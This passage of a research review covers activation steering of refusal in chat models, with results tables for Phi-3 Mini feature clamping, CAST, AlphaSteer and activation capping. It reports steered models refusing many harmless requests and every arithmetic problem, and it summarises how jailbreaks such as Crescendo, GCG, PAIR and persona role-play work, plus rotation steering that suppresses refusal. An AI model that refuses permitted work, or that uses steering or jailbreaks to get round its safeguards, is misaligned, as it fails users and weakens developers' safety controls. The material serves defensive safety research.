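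A better estimate of a direction can also widen the range of usable steering strengths. When Bas and Novak computed a vector from more contrasting examples, they could raise the coefficient further before quality collapsed. The distance between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with trait scores across the 50 behaviours. Anthropic, by contrast, found the same usable range for all 29 features. But those features came from one dictionary in one model, and the researchers tested only nine steering factors, so they could have missed smaller differences.

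Larger models can also collapse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B across its first 16 layers and tested it on 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 3, one response began with the same formatting marker repeated four times instead of an answer. Such a response contains no harmful help, so an evaluator who counts only harmful answers could mistake a broken model for a safe one.

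### Repetition in base models and resistance in chat models

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared steering with prompting and light fine-tuning in four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained to act as an assistant. The targets were 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots and golf, which the models had to work into answers to vague requests such as "Describe a place". A separate experiment tried to remove toxic language, and neither experiment targeted refusal or authority.

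In the base versions, fluency and instruction following fell significantly whenever steering succeeded in adding the concept, at least partly because of repetition. One model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Difference-of-means steering offered the best compromise among the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was both more fluent and more relevant to the concept. For removing toxicity, however, all three steering methods worked better than prompting or fine-tuning.

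Macocco and colleagues also compared automatic measures with a judge model's ratings. Perplexity had a correlation of 0 with rated fluency. In one example, a passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.3. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency.

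The ratings of instruction following are less reliable than the ratings of fluency. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 texts themselves and compared their ratings with the judge's. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. The judge often gave full marks to a text that merely elaborated on the request, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief".

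In the instruction-tuned versions, steering barely added the concepts. The text stayed fluent and relevant, mostly because steering left it almost unchanged. Steering still affected toxicity, but less than in the base versions. The paper does not report steering strengths, so some of the vectors may have been too weak for the instruction-tuned models. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering did change its fine-tuned models, although mostly in ways unrelated to the target.

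Researchers have repeatedly steered refusal in chat models, so these models don't resist steering in general. Refusal may be easier to steer because instruction tuning teaches it. Almost any request requires a chat model to either comply or refuse, but its answer to "Imagine a world" doesn't normally depend on the concept of carrots. Macocco and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Following an instruction at the expense of the answer

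A steered model can also follow an instruction but still give a worse answer. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) steered four instruction-tuned models of up to 9 billion parameters towards constraints on format, length and wording. Each steering direction came from comparing requests with and without the constraint. Steering made the models better at obeying particular instructions but did not change whose instructions they obeyed, so the result is not evidence about instruction authority.

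For format constraints, they chose the strength separately for each activation h:

c = z̄ − h·v

Here z̄ is the average component along v when the prompt contains the instruction. As with clamping, an activation whose component along v already equals z̄ stays the same, which limits the risk of steering too strongly. Stolfo and colleagues also chose the layer using separate data and a perplexity check, and applied no steering if no layer helped.

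When the prompt omitted the format instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, compliance was already between 60 and 90%, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions about what a good response to each request should contain, then used them to score the quality of the response. It did not see the constraint. When the prompt included the instruction, steering lowered the quality score slightly in three of the four models. When the prompt left it out, steering caused a somewhat larger drop, similar to the drop from adding the instruction without steering. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the constraint itself. A few responses were repetitive or nonsensical, which the constraint can't explain.

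Length shows the tension most clearly. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at a strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. The shortest version was a fluent sentence but barely gave a plot. To steer against particular words, Stolfo and colleagues had to subtract the direction for including them, because a direction computed from instructions not to use a word made that word more likely.

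### Rotation and refusal

Angular Steering suggests that steering refusal need not cost much. Vu and Nguyen tested it on six instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They rotate each activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the refusal direction. The other, b₂, captures how estimates of that direction vary between layers. If P is the part of h that lies in the plane, rotation to an angle θ gives

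h' = h − P + ‖P‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Suppose h = (3, 4, 12) and the plane consists of the first two numbers, so P has length 5. Rotation to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and rotation to 180° gives (−5, 0, 12). Rotation to any angle preserves the third number and the total length of 13, so the edit cannot make the activation unusually long. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction.

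Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version every 10° around the circle. Refusal of harmful requests was high over one arc and low over the opposite one, though this effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on six reduced benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed close to the unsteered level in five models, but Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it often found the right answer but did not write it in the required format. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models were often incoherent over a wide arc, but the larger models remained coherent.

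The choice of plane made a large difference to perplexity. Vu and Nguyen compared their fixed plane with one defined by the refusal direction and the current activation, the plane in which activation addition and projection removal operate:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, mean (maximum) | Activation's own plane, mean (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
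| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The high maxima in the last column match Vu and Nguyen's observation that this plane often produced gibberish. The averages are harder to interpret, since Llama-3.2-3B had a much lower average in the plane with more gibberish. Perplexity also fell when the models complied with harmful requests, because the harmful answers were more predictable under the unsteered models than the refusals were.

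These results don't show that rotation has smaller side effects than well-tuned activation addition. When Vu and Nguyen tuned both methods to suppress refusal, the methods worked about equally well. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a classifier judged 87.5% of responses harmful under either method. The tests of fluency and general ability compared rotations in two planes and didn't compare rotation to tuned addition. Even in the activation's own plane, benchmark accuracy was close to normal near 90°, the angle that corresponds to projection removal. Rotation's clearest advantage is that an imprecise setting does less damage.

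The benchmarks may also be an easy test for the adaptive version. Their questions are harmless, and harmless prompts tend to have a negative component along the refusal direction, so the adaptive rule probably left many of their activations unchanged. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, which was enough to detect the collapse in Qwen2.5-3B but too few to rule out a loss of a point or two. The refusal tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the steered models would decline harmless ones.

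## Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues amplified one sparse autoencoder feature in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion parameters. The model refused more harmful requests, as intended, but became much worse at history questions and school arithmetic, which have no obvious connection to refusal. Vu and Nguyen, by contrast, found that steering refusal did little damage to most of their models. O'Brien and colleagues posted their paper in November 2024 and presented it at an ICML workshop in 2025.

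### How they found the feature

O'Brien and colleagues trained an autoencoder at every sixth layer of the model on about 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some chat conversations and attempted jailbreaks. They steered at layer 6, where the autoencoder reconstructed activations far better than at the other layers.

To find candidate features, they gave the model one request, "Write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail", and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each one to 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which hide the request in a role play or hypothetical scenario.

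Only 13 of the 52 features raised refusal of harmful prompts above the unsteered rate of 57.5%. Evidently, many features that are active during refusals do not cause them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports the same problem in Google's Gemma 2 models, where features that were active on text about a concept often failed to steer the models towards it.

Feature 22373 had the largest effect. It raised refusal of harmful prompts to 97%, but it also raised refusal of harmless ones from 6% to 65%. With the runner-up, feature 20528, the rates were 84% for harmful prompts and 18% for harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose 22373 for the main experiment because it produced the most refusals of harmful prompts, but it distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless ones. The gap between its two refusal rates was 32 points, compared with 52 for the unsteered model and about 67 for 20528,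 which they would have picked if they had chosen by the gap.

The model's output usually began to change at clamp values above 10. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran the main tests at 10, which they considered the best balance, and at 12, for developers who put safety first.

### Effects on refusals and benchmarks

Besides Wild Guard, the refusal tests included XSTest, a set of short harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless ones contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

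| Test | Unsteered | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmful prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |

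Clamping the feature at 10 raised refusal on Wild Guard by 32 points for harmful prompts and 35 points for harmless ones. The steered model refused more often overall but was no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusal by another 5 points on harmful prompts and 28 points on harmless ones.

The TruthfulQA loss is larger than it looks. The model had to judge each statement true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. Clamping the feature at 12 cut the model's margin over guessing from 15 points to 4, a loss of about three quarters. The margin fell by the same proportion on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

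A system prompt with safety instructions also raised refusal of harmless XSTest prompts, to 55%, which was more than either clamp did, but no benchmark score fell by more than a point. Attention steering, which makes the model attend more strongly to those instructions, reduced MMLU to 56.3% and GSM8K to 69.1%. Clamping autoencoder features is therefore not the only method that damages general ability, although the system prompt increased refusal without such damage.

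The system prompt also seemed to protect better against Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. The attack succeeded 56% of the time without intervention, 33% with the feature clamped to 12 and 29% with the system prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues also report a 71% success rate with what appears to be the same system prompt, and they attribute such discrepancies to the difficulty of using a language model as judge. The Crescendo averages can't be used to rank the methods.

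### Wrong answers without refusals

The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused questions. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its benchmark answers and found none. MMLU accuracy also fell in all 57 subjects, including mathematics and marketing, where there is little to refuse.

It also chose option C far more often than before, although the correct answers were spread about evenly over the four letters. A habit like this can lower a score without any loss of knowledge. If the model had defaulted to C on three quarters of the questions and answered the rest as well as before, it would have scored

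0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 68.8% ≈ 36%

which is the score it got at a clamp of 12. But a uniform habit doesn't fit the results by subject. Anatomy fell from 63% to 50%, while high-school European history fell from 77% to 25%, the level of guessing. Nor can it explain GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number and has no options to choose from.

Four of the five largest losses were in professional medicine and the three high-school history subjects. Questions in these subjects are often long because they describe a patient or quote a passage. If the clamp acts on every token of the prompt, the disturbance could build up over a long question. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also doesn't account for marketing, which had the fourth-largest loss even though its questions are usually short.

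These checks rule out open refusal as the cause of the losses in the main experiment. At least three explanations remain: the autoencoder may have corrupted the activations, the clamp may have been too strong, or the feature may have represented more than refusal.

### Reconstruction error

O'Brien and colleagues added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after the edit, so the next layer receives the original activation plus a multiple of the feature's direction. Otherwise, replacing the activation with its imperfect reconstruction could harm the model even without any steering. With the error added back, any harm must come from the size or direction of the added vector.

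They also ran the autoencoder without steering. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, GSM8K rose to 85.7% and TruthfulQA rose to 66.3%. Adding the reconstruction error back would have restored the original activations and left the scores unchanged, so this run probably omitted that correction. If so, uncorrected reconstruction lowered MMLU by about 2 points. Clamping feature 22373 to 12 lowered it by 33 points, so reconstruction error could explain little of that loss even if the main experiment also omitted the correction.

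Reconstruction quality can still matter indirectly, because a poor autoencoder may learn poor directions. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering image models with autoencoder features helped on datasets that the autoencoder reconstructed well. Steering reduced accuracy by 3% and 6% in two tests on one set of images, where the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini was much better than that, since the model kept almost all of its accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions.

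### Excessive strength

The jump in damage between the two clamp values suggests that the steering was too strong. Raising the clamp by a fifth, from 10 to 12, more than tripled the loss on MMLU, from 10 points to 33, and almost quadrupled it on GSM8K, from 13 to 47. Results from other settings in the same paper support this explanation:

| Setting | Harmful refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
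|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| 22373 and 20528 at 4 | not reported | not reported | 65.8% | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| 22373 and 20528 at 5 | not reported | not reported | 64.2% | 83.7% | 64.5% |
| 22373 and 20528 at 6 | not reported | not reported | 61.7% | 81.7% | 61.8% |
| 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% | 55.2% |
| 22373 and 20528 at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% | 53.2% |

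With both features clamped to 4, all three benchmark scores were within about a point of those from the unsteered autoencoder, and the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 54% to 13%. GCG appends a string of tokens optimised to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. The drop probably overstates how well steering protects against GCG, because O'Brien and colleagues optimised the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who knew about the steering could have optimised them against the steered model.

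Weak steering did little against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Clamping feature 22373 alone reduced PAIR's success rate from 91% to 82% at a clamp value of 6, to 41% at 10 and to 10% at 12. A developer who lowered the clamp would therefore lose some of the protection.

### A feature that does more than one thing

Strength can't be the whole explanation, because different features did different kinds of damage. Feature 20528 at strength 12 and feature 22373 at strength 10 lowered MMLU scores by 11 and 10 points. But feature 20528 lowered GSM8K by 6 points and TruthfulQA by 10, while feature 22373 lowered them by 13 and 5. If the harm came only from pushing the activations too far, there would be no obvious reason for one feature to do more damage on GSM8K and the other on TruthfulQA.

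The clearest comparison comes from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which O'Brien and colleagues repeated the search and found two more refusal features. At the settings below, both raised refusal of harmful prompts to exactly the same rate:

| Test | Unsteered | Feature 22992 at 2.5 | Feature 28305 at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, Wild Guard | 59.8% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
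| Harmless prompts refused, Wild Guard | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 38.9% | 76.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 68.7% | 52.8% | 67.3% |

For the same gain in refusals, amplifying one feature halved the arithmetic score, while amplifying the other barely changed it, so much of the damage must depend on which feature a developer picks. Even with the better feature, the model's GSM8K score fell from 61% at a clamp of 2.5 to 7% at 3.0.

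A search based only on refusals cannot find the safer feature. O'Brien and colleagues also note that their dictionary was small. A larger one might split a broad feature into several narrower ones, which could allow more precise steering.

They tested whether feature 22373 was already present in harmless text by multiplying its existing value instead of setting it to a constant. Multiplying zero leaves it unchanged, so this edit should do nothing where the feature is absent. Multiplying by 100 barely affected the benchmarks, but multiplying by 250 reduced MMLU to 43.7%. They concluded that the feature was present in the benchmark questions. However, they seem to have multiplied its value before the autoencoder discards all but the 32 strongest features. A value of 0.04, normally too small to count as active, would become 10. The test therefore doesn't show that the feature had a real role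 in answering those questions.

At a factor of 500, MMLU fell to 1.8%. Lost knowledge can't produce a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the responses can't have been valid answer letters. The same is true of Llama at the highest clamps. No benchmark answers were refusals in the main Phi-3 Mini experiment, but this may not hold in these extreme settings.

As a control, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about philosophy. This lowered scores on some benchmarks more than clamping the refusal feature did. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model discussed Kant's theory of the self, and it named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. It still correctly located the United Nations headquarters. They concluded that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering rather than a trade-off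 between safety and ability. The control supports that, but it is only one feature, taken from the same Molotov cocktail refusal as the refusal feature, and the paper doesn't report the usual comparison with a random vector of the same length.

Results from a newer model give some support for this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three features unrelated to refusal in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, so the drop again depended heavily on the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found that such differences between features are partly predictable before steering.

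### Newer models and better feature selection

Results from one small model are enough to show that amplifying a refusal feature can have large and unexpected side effects, but not how common such features are or whether the side effects shrink in larger models. Phi-3 Mini dates from 2024, and the main results come from one feature, one layer and one autoencoder. A test on Llama 3.1 8B extends the finding to a second model, but it used the same procedure, again at layer 6.

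*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) repeated the single-prompt search in two newer models from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. It used a request for hacking instructions as the prompt and added the chosen feature's direction at layer 18 in the smaller model and layer 19 in the larger. In the larger model, refusal of harmful XSTest prompts rose from 69% to 95%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 3% to 52%. In the smaller model, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 60% to 76%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 4% to 10%.

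He and colleagues also included the random control that the Phi-3 Mini study lacked. Steering Qwen3-4B along a random feature reduced refusal of harmful XSTest prompts to 2%. They took this as evidence that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. This is uncertain because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and so would have counted gibberish as compliance. Their study replicates the over-refusal, but it does not test the loss of general ability because they did not run MMLU, GSM8K or TruthfulQA on the steered models.

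The best evidence that much of the benchmark loss is avoidable comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, by Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026). They steered four chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. They ran harmful requests with and without a jailbreak prompt around them, and compared activations on the words that the two versions shared. They selected features that the jailbreak shifted consistently across many requests, then moved these features, often tens or hundreds at once, back towards their values without the jailbreak.

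In at least three of the four models, MMLU accuracy stayed almost unchanged while resistance to jailbreaks rose substantially. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including the one on Phi-3 Mini, did badly because they steered only a handful of features. Their own tests on Llama suggest that how the features are chosen matters more. When they dropped either the comparison of shared words or the statistical filter, the trade-off between safety and general ability worsened, and when they dropped both, the model became very safe but largely useless.

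The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Assogba and colleagues steered at layers 14 to 20, used different autoencoders and chose the steering strength that gave the most safety within a set limit on damage. Their measure of general ability also excluded refusals of harmless requests, so it is weak evidence about over-refusal.

They also did not eliminate the side effects. As resistance to jailbreaks rose, scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, fell roughly linearly in all four models. O'Brien and colleagues did not run IFEval, so Phi-3 Mini may have had the same problem undetected.

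## Steering refusal only on harmful requests

Constant steering adds the refusal direction to every prompt, so it also makes a model decline harmless requests and can ruin its arithmetic, as happened with Phi-3 Mini. Several methods aim to limit these effects on ordinary requests. Conditional activation steering (CAST) applies the edit only when a prompt looks harmful. AlphaSteer computes an edit that nearly vanishes on ordinary prompts, and activation capping changes only activations that fall below a floor. COAST steers every prompt but searches for the edit that disturbs other features least.

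### A switch that depends on the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary refusal direction. The condition vector c helps to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model adds v only if its activation passes a test against c:

h' = h + f(s)αv, where s = cos(h, proj_c h)

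Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0), and the cosine of the angle between (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 0.6. If the rule is to refuse above a threshold of 0.5, the model adds the refusal direction v, but with a threshold of 0.7 it adds nothing. Once a prompt meets the condition, the model adds v at every later step of its response.

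To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the main direction of variation between the two groups. They then ran a grid search over layers, thresholds and whether to trigger refusal above or below the threshold, and kept the combination that best balanced missed harmful prompts against false alarms. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the best combination used layer 7 and triggered refusal when the similarity was below 0.048.

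They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. Three of the results were:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, the unsteered Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The steered Hermes 2 Pro still failed to refuse about 17% of the harmful prompts. Either the switch missed them or the refusal direction was too weak, and refusal rates alone can't show which.

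The harmless test prompts were an easy test for false triggers because they came from Alpaca, the same source as the harmless calibration prompts. The main experiments measured only refusal, so they would not have detected a loss of knowledge or mathematical ability.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything outside one subject, such as health. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others. For example, a rule that allowed only hate speech excluded other prompts more reliably than one that allowed only legal questions.

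### An edit that vanishes on ordinary requests

Instead of a switch, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use a matrix Δ that computes a different edit for each activation:

h' = h + αΔh

The matrix Δ is meant to map an activation h to zero on harmless prompts and to the refusal direction r on harmful ones. It is a product, Δ = WP, where P removes the parts of the activation that harmless prompts use and W maps what is left to r.

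Suppose the activations of three harmless prompts are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0). They all lie on the first axis, so the second axis is their null space, the set of directions along which none of them extends. P keeps only that axis, which means P(x, y) = (0, y). A harmful prompt at (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If r = (2, 0), W has to turn (0, 4) into (2, 0), and the complete edit is

Δ(x, y) = (y/4)r = (y/2, 0)

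With α = 1, the harmful prompt moves from (3, 4) to (5, 4). The harmless prompt stays at (3, 0) because its second number is 0, which leaves W nothing to act on. The edit is along the first axis, where harmless prompts have large components. The null-space projection limits which activations move, but not the direction they move in.

The example also shows how the method can fail. A harmless prompt at (3, 1), slightly off the calibration line, gets a quarter of the full refusal edit. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request well enough to put its activation at (3, 0) gets no edit.

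Real activations extend at least slightly along almost every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts, measured how far they extend along each direction, and treated the 60% of directions with the smallest values as empty. They then fitted W by least squares on 2,000 harmful prompts, with a penalty on large matrices to limit overfitting. The whole procedure took 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

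### Both methods on the same models

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST and with constant steering in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They applied seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions and kept all seven out of AlphaSteer's calibration data. The XSTest scores below cover only that benchmark's harmless prompts. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with reference answers. These apparently come from the unsteered model, since it scores exactly 50%.

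| Model | Method | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| | Constant | 100.0% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 67% | 96% |
| | Constant | 100.0% | 71.6% | 4.5% | 2% | 1% |
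| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 44% | 79% |
| | Constant | 99.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 24.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 48.5% | 43% | 79% |

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues found that in Llama, most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. A rule that triggers when similarity is below a small threshold, like the one in Hermes 2 Pro, applies to any prompt with little component along c, which may be why unfamiliar prompts trigger it. The problem barely showed on XSTest, where CAST still answered 90% of the harmless prompts in Llama.

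CAST also missed some attacks. AIM is a jailbreak prompt that tells the model to ignore ethics. Llama refused it 92% of the time and Qwen 25%, both with and without CAST, which suggests that the switch did not turn on. CAST was a competitor's method, so Sheng and colleagues may not have tuned it as well as its developers would have. Adding mathematics problems to the harmless calibration prompts might have prevented the worst failure. AlphaSteer's own calibration set included 900 of them.

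AlphaSteer's scores stayed close to those of the unsteered models. Each mathematics test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The size of the safety gain depends on the judge. GPT-4o, which produced the figures in the table, counted an attack as blocked only if the model explicitly refused. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge, Llama blocked 71% of attacks without steering and 99% with AlphaSteer, a gain of 28 points instead of the 44 measured with GPT-4o. On Cipher, an attack that hides the request in a code, the unsteered model blocked no attacks according to GPT-4o and all of them according to Llama Guard.

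### Harmless prompts unlike the calibration set

AlphaSteer protects ordinary requests only if the harmless prompts used for calibration cover the directions in which those requests lie. With fewer harmless prompts, it behaves more like constant steering. When Sheng and colleagues reduced the harmless set from 14,000 prompts to 3,000, Llama's average over the four utility tests fell from 67% to 53%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 1,000 prompts, GSM8K accuracy was 46%, and the model refused almost every attack.

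Removing all mathematics problems from the calibration set did much less damage. The largest loss Sheng and colleagues found was 4 points, on GSM8K in Qwen. To explain this, they measured coverage, the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the directions the calibration prompts use. The harmless prompt at (3, 1) in the example has a coverage of 9/10. Without the mathematics data, coverage for mathematics problems fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so other prompts evidently used most of the same directions.

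The share of directions treated as empty controls the same trade-off. Raising it from 60% to 90% in Llama increased the refusal of attacks from 92% to 98% and lowered average utility from 67% to 63%. At 99%, utility fell to 42%. With a small neural network in place of the matrix W, the model refused about as many attacks but answered only 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts instead of 91%.

Reducing the steering strength can remove protection abruptly. FlipAttack disguises requests by reversing words or characters. Against one version of this attack, Llama refused 84% of requests at the standard strength of 0.5, 18% at 0.45 and none at 0.4. AlphaSteer did better against GCG strings optimised with full knowledge of the steering, a harder test than O'Brien and colleagues ran. The steered model resisted 95.5% of these attacks, compared with 79.5% under constant steering and 57.5% without steering.

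AlphaSteer did less well in an outside test. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reran it on three models and compared the trade-off between steering effect and MMLU accuracy, which Sheng and colleagues had not measured. AlphaSteer did worse in all three than the paper's own method, which adjusts the steering strength separately for each token, and it lost the most accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B. Like the outside test of CAST, which was also less favourable than the original experiments, this one came from the developers of a competing method.

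### A floor under the assistant persona

Activation capping works on a different direction. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a criminal, and the model then answers in character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model has moved from its usual persona. They averaged its activations during ordinary replies and subtracted the average while it played roles drawn from a list of 275 characters. Capping sets a minimum τ for the component along the resulting direction v:

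h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the activation (3, 4) falls 2 short of the floor and becomes (5, 4). The activation (7, 4) is above the floor and stays the same.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile across 912,000 responses, which included ordinary replies and role play. Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These models are much larger than those used to test AlphaSteer, but Lu and colleagues point out that neither is a frontier model.

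The cap probably edits ordinary replies more often than its description suggests. Lu and colleagues report that the average value for ordinary replies is about equal to the floor. If replies are spread evenly around that average, the cap would raise about half of them, though most of these edits would be small.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that used personas. Lu and colleagues report no loss of performance on the 541 instruction-following problems in IFEval, 1,400 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K, or EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. The mathematics sample is ten times as large as the one for AlphaSteer. But to choose the setting, Lu and colleagues added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset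 a loss on another. They also seem to have used the same test prompts to choose the setting and to report its results, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

The main drawback is a weaker effect on harmful responses, about 40% of which remained. Capping also offers little protection against a harmful request that the model would answer in its usual persona. Distance from that persona correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (between 0.39 and 0.52). Playing an angel moved the model about as far from the persona as playing a demon did, so the cap pulls both back, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

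Requests for a particular literary voice also move a model away from the assistant persona, so capping may harm creative writing, which none of the four benchmarks tests. Capping still allows some role play. In one conversation, the capped Qwen played an insider-trading broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

The floor may also be wrong for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured where the average ordinary reply in each language lies relative to the English floor, and found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer. If a language's average lies below the floor, capping would change ordinary replies in that language even when the model had not left its usual persona. The paper measured activations, so it doesn't show how much worse the replies would be.

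None of the papers introducing these four methods names a deployed product that uses any of them. Three of the capping paper's five authors work at Anthropic, and the paper describes using capping in production as an open challenge.

### Choosing the edit that disturbs least

COAST addresses a separate problem, which is how to steer a given prompt with the least damage to everything else. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, rescale the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. They then look for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen component a along the target, so d·x = a. Many activations meet both requirements. COAST looks for the one that minimises

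(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

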